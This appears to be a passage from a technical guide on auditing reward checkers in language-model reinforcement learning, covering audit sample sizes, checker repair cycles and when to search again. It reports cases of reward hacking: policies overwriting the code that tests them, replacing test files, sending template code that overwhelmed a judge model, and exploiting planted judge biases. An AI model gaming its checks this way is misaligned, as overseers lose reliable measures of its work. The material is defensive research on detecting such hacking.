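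Labeling flagged outputs is the best way to show that a training run rewarded too many bad outputs. In the million-output example, suppose the auditor will reject the run if more than 0.2% of its passing outputs are bad. The flagged outputs alone exceed that limit if more than 2,000 of the 4,000 are bad. If 75 of 100 randomly chosen flagged outputs are bad, that is enough evidence to reject the run without labeling any unflagged outputs.

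To show that the rate is below a limit, the auditor mostly needs labels for unflagged outputs. With 200 flagged outputs labeled and the same method as before, showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 2,100 labeled unflagged outputs, none of them bad. Lowering the limit to 0.4% raises that number to about 5,000. Any bad outputs in the sample would raise these numbers further.

If the aim is the most precise estimate of the rate, a standard result in survey statistics gives the best split. The number of labels in each part should be proportional to

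N √(s(1 − s)),

where N is the number of outputs in that part and s is the share that are bad. Like Uesato and colleagues' method, this uses a square root, so a part with a higher bad share gets more labels per output, but not in full proportion to its risk. If 75% of the flagged outputs and 0.01% of the unflagged ones are bad, about 180 of 1,200 labels should go to the flagged part. If 0.1% of the unflagged outputs are bad, only about 60 should.

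The auditor doesn't know these shares in advance, but can estimate the share of flagged outputs that are bad from a small pilot sample. The pilot will probably contain no bad unflagged outputs, and putting a share of zero into the formula would assign no labels to the unflagged part. The auditor should instead assume a small positive share for that part, such as the highest acceptable rate, and fix the final sample sizes before labelling begins.

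## Repairing the checker and searching again as the policy trains

Knowing the cause of a miss lets someone change the checker, but the change may block only the examples the auditor has seen, or it may block good outputs too. Suppose the checker has the loose tolerance that passes 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. If a programmer makes it reject any answer that is off by exactly one, it will catch every miss on the auditor's list but still pass 10,000.5. Requiring an exact match would catch 10,000.5, but it would also reject 0.30000000000000004, which many programs print for 0.1 + 0.2.

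A repair cycle tests for both problems:

1. Fix the cause of the miss.
2. Run a set of known good outputs, including correct answers in unusual forms, and confirm that they still pass.
3. Run misses that the person making the repair has never seen. These should include new variants of the repaired kind and, if the search found enough, some whole kinds.
4. Search the repaired checker again.

The auditor can't use the misses that guided a repair to measure how well it worked. If the programmer worked from 40 misses, a checker that had only memorised those 40 would reject them all, as would a checker with no faults left. The auditor can tell the two apart by testing variants held back at random. If the repaired checker rejects all 60 held-back variants, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of similar variants that still pass. The auditor can use these variants only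 once. If two of the 60 pass and the programmer adjusts the repair until the checker rejects them, the next test needs new variants.

Holding back whole kinds of bad answers matters most when someone repairs a judge model by training it on examples. The judge may have become better at detecting bad answers in general, or it may only recognise the kinds in its training set. Testing it on kinds it has never seen helps show which is true. Gupta and Joshi report that fresh searches have still found misses in judges that researchers had already hardened, so the cycle ends with another search.

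Testing the checker on good outputs matters just as much, because a checker that rejects everything misses no bad ones. If 300 known good outputs all pass, at most about 1% of similar ones should fail. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Thaman in which hardening the graders for tool-using agents cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success on the tasks.

### Repair tests that reject the correct solution

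Rajan automated the repair of 11 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified audit. A language model wrote new tests meant to reject the known wrong patches, and a judge model voted three times on whether each test would reject them. The judge rated 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired.

Rajan then ran 8 of the 24 tests that the judge had approved, and only one worked. Six failed on the correct solution, and the test runner could not load the other. One of the six expected a function called "escape" to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, when the function does the opposite. The judge had identified what each test was supposed to check but missed that the test itself was wrong. Adding such a test would make the checker reject the wrong patch, but the policy would also get no reward for a correct one.

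In the next version, Rajan ran each new test on the correct solution before the judge saw it, and asked for another test if that one failed. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct solution.

| Procedure | Tasks declared repaired |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10 of 11 |
| Run on the correct solution, then judge, no retries | 3 of 11 |
| Run on the correct solution, then judge, with retries | 9 of 11 |
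| The same, with one judge vote instead of three | 8 of 11 |

Rajan calculated the second figure from existing tests instead of running that version separately. Retries account for most of the recovery, and a plain request for more tests worked as well as a request for tests of different properties. The version with retries cost $3.60, less than the $5.57 for the judge alone.

Even the figure of 9 may be too high, because it relies on the judge to decide whether a test stops the wrong patch, and such votes were often wrong. It is safer to run each test on both patches and add it only if the correct one passes and the wrong one fails. Running the test on several different correct patches also helps, because a test can require a detail that only the reference fix has, as some of Yu and colleagues' tests did.

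### Why a rate measured before training can expire

A repaired checker will probably still miss some bad outputs, and a random audit can estimate how often the policy produces them. That estimate starts to become outdated when training resumes, because rewarding them can make some of them more frequent.

How fast a miss spreads depends partly on how its reward compares with the alternatives. Suppose that on some task a share x of the policy's outputs use a certain trick, which passes with probability m, while its honest attempts pass with probability h. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each reward with the group's average, which is about xm + (1 − x)h. The trick's average advantage is therefore

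m − [xm + (1 − x)h] = (1 − x)(m − h).

Since the trick appears in a share x of the outputs, the total push that training gives it is roughly proportional to

x(1 − x)(m − h).

This leaves out chance differences between groups and the algorithm's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The push is zero if the policy never produces the trick, and negative if honest attempts pass more often than the trick. For a given x, it is largest when the trick always passes on a task the policy can't solve honestly.

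A checker's miss rate can also rise without the policy learning any trick, because a better policy may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of a judge that had no reference answers. The share of wrong answers it missed rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing them got stronger. That study did not involve reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that checkers with reference answers deteriorate in the same way.

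### Planted faults in an arithmetic checker

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) examines which checker errors do the most damage in training. The researchers planted faults in an otherwise exact checker and trained two models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew the right answers, so they could track the models' true accuracy separately from the reward.

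| What the checker wrongly passed | Final accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Final accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models started at 20.6% and 16.2%. Passing a random half of all wrong answers did much less harm than passing only those close to the right answer. When the checker accepted close answers, the miss rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, so an audit of the starting model would have been out of date almost immediately.

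A lower starting rate did not guarantee a better result either. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers, so that it lay entirely above or below the right answer, the models did worse than with the full range. They suggest that the models learned to overestimate or underestimate from the one-sided range.

The trigger words themselves account for little of the harm. Models rewarded for "Certainly" learned to open with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, while models rewarded for "python" learned to write something like a Python program followed by an arbitrary number as its output.

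Egashira and colleagues attribute such differences to two factors: how often the policy produces the behaviour at the start, and how well the behaviour goes with correct answers. They measure the second by the behaviour's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have if the checker made no errors. They also trained models with dozens of three-word triggers, including these four:

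| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common at the start, and the model rewarded for it learned to solve the sums without it. Both triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread. They stopped the model from improving, because even its wrong answers earned a reward, but they did not ruin it.

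Gupta and Joshi summarise the experiments by saying that the drop in accuracy follows the product of initial frequency and conditional advantage. Egashira and colleagues don't multiply the two, and the four examples suggest that the product is only a rough guide. "Let me verify" has a negative product, yet it did less damage than either trigger with a positive product.

The trigger's reliability also affects training. When "python" made an output pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger and trained almost normally. The formula above suggests this is because an arbitrary number with "python" then passes about half the time, so honest attempts earn more reward once over half of them succeed. If the trigger always works, honest attempts can never earn more.

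In another run, the checker had the fault throughout, but it did not affect training because the instruction-tuned model never wrote "python".

### What to record about each kind of miss

These results suggest that a searcher should record three numbers for each kind of miss: how often the policy already produces it (x), how reliably it passes (m), and how often honest attempts pass on the same tasks (h). Here are three invented tricks:

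| Trick | x | m | h | x(1 − x)(m − h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent guess that can fool a judge | 10% | 30% | 60% | −0.027 |
| An answer within the loose tolerance | 2% | 100% | 60% | 0.008 |
| Replacing the file that holds the tests | 0.001% | 100% | 10% | 0.000009 |

The guess causes the most misses now, about 3% of all outputs, but training should make it rarer because honest attempts earn more reward. The near-correct answer will probably become more common. Replacing the test file barely affects today's miss rate, but it has the largest advantage when it occurs, about 0.9, so it's worth repairing the checker to catch it before the policy does it more often.

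The searcher should record h for each task as well as on average. On a task that the policy never solves honestly, h is zero and training reinforces even the guess. All three numbers change as the policy trains, so the searcher has to measure them again.

A stronger check on a sample can show whether outputs that use the trick are correct more or less often than the others. This comparison is a version of Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage, and it helps predict whether a trick that spreads will only stop the policy from improving or will destroy its ability to do the task.

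### Using a short training run as a search

Training sometimes exposes a weakness before the auditor finds it. For example, the Gaia2 agent trained by Froger and colleagues sent the template code described earlier instead of answers. In one message, the agent promised to name the person with whom the user had the most calendar events, but then wrote a long string of conditional statements. The code overwhelmed the judge model.

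Froger and colleagues added the same check on message style to every task and found that it prevented further cheating in follow-up training. They do not report how often the trick occurred before or after the repair.

The checker's good results on hand-labelled action sequences offer little reassurance here, because those sequences came from running various models on the benchmark, not from a policy that training had pushed towards the checker's weaknesses.

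An auditor can search for such weaknesses by training a copy of the policy against the checker, studying what the copy learns, and then discarding it. The copy starts with the same behavior as the real policy, so the real policy could plausibly learn any trick the copy learns. Training also makes the trick more frequent and so easier to notice. However, the auditor has to pay for the training and still needs an adjudicator to tell a new trick from real improvement.

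A short training run can miss a weakness that the policy takes longer to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B with a judge model that graded responses and added a bonus for a planted bias, such as a preference for responses that praise themselves. Across eight combinations of bias and dataset, the policy began to exploit the bias in six, at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478, and never did in the other two. A run of 100 steps would have exposed two of the eight, and 400 steps would have exposed four.

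Whether the model learned to exploit a bias also depended on the tasks. It learned to exploit a bias towards a strict format on instruction-following tasks but never on medical questions, and the reverse happened with a bias towards phrases of blessing. A trial run should therefore use the same tasks as the real one.

Wang and colleagues found that the model took longer to exploit features that were less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones early in training. For the two features it took longest to exploit, the odds of appearing in a successful response during the first 60 steps were a little over half the odds of appearing in an unsuccessful one. For the other four, the odds were roughly equal.

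Most biases spread quickly once the model found them. In five of the six exploited cases, the share of outputs with the feature rose by at least 40% in the next 100 steps. The exception was the strict format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked. These timings are for planted biases and graded scores, so a natural fault in a pass/fail checker might take more or less time to emerge.

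The auditor should also run more than one copy, because chance affects what each one learns. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses. If a fault has a 50% chance of showing up in any one run, three independent runs still have a one in eight chance of missing it. They also cite work by Wu and Tang on policies that could overwrite the program evaluating them. The policies' early attempts to cheat failed and became less frequent, but later ones succeeded. A trial that ended before the later attempts would have made the checker look safe.

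### Why many misses don't spread

Policies leave many checker faults unexploited. The share of rewarded misses stayed flat in Zhang's main runs, and Gupta and Joshi describe other cases in which policies failed to exploit an available weakness. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, eight models could overwrite the code that tested their work, but only two learned to do it through reinforcement learning alone.

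Cheating can also begin before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on examples of another model's work, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The others cheated little or not at all. Auditing the examples used for earlier training can therefore reveal a trick the policy will start with.

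Across their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger do gradual or limited harm. This explains both the collapses Egashira and colleagues reported and Zhang's flat results, but it is easier to apply after training than before, because an auditor can measure whether the policy already produces a trick more easily than predict whether it will start to.

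The evidence that misses need not grow also comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. The survey found audits of checkers for agents' tasks but no studies that trained a policy with them, so even the brief account from Gaia2 is useful. Zhang's flat result is a good reason not to panic over every rare miss, but with evidence this limited, it is still worth searching for them.

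### When to search again

A reasonable schedule ties the searches to the points at which either the policy or the checker has changed:

| When | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Before training | search and repair, audit a random sample, make a few short training runs |
| At regular checkpoints | run the detectors, label a new random sample, search the current policy's outputs |
| After any change to the checker | repeat the repair cycle and measure the rates again |
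| After finding a new kind of miss | write a detector and run it on all earlier logs |

Before training, the search continues until it meets a stopping rule like those described earlier. The auditor then records x, m and h for each unrepaired kind as a baseline for later checkpoints. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, but a long run also needs checks in between.

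A kind of miss becomes easier to find as it spreads, so the checkpoint samples can be small if they are frequent enough. Suppose one kind accounts for 0.1% of passing outputs and its odds double every 20 steps. A random sample of 100 passing outputs has about a 10% chance of including it now. After 100 steps, its share is about 3%, and a sample of the same size has about a 96% chance of including it. An auditor who waits 200 steps between samples may not find it until it makes up about half of all passing outputs.

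A change to the checker can be as small as a new judge prompt or a different setting. Gupta and Joshi report that two configurations of one mathematics library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of answers that were all mathematically identical to the reference. After any such change, the auditor should rerun the checker on the stored good outputs and old misses, then search again and draw a new random sample.

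Repairing the checker doesn't immediately remove a behavior the policy has already learned. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with an exact one on some training steps. Using the exact checker once every 10 steps mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

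Repairing the checker may leave the policy with little to learn from when almost every output uses the trick. If 99% of outputs use it and each group has eight outputs, only about 8% of groups will contain at least one honest attempt. In the other groups, every output fails the repaired checker, so the rewards are all equal and the policy learns nothing from them. It may then be better to return to a checkpoint from before the trick spread.

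The logs help the auditor choose that checkpoint. The auditor can run the detector for a newly found trick over all earlier passing outputs to see when the trick first appeared, how quickly it spread and how many times it was rewarded. The auditor can also run the repaired checker on old passing outputs and send a random sample of those that now fail to the adjudicator, since the repair may wrongly reject some good outputs. Both methods require saving the full outputs and the version of the checker that scored them.

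Wang and colleagues built an agent to look for kinds of cheating that have no detector yet. It reads the training logs and tries to identify when cheating began. The logs show each output with its prompt, score and training step. Gupta and Joshi report that the agent, which had no access to the judge, flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited the judge.
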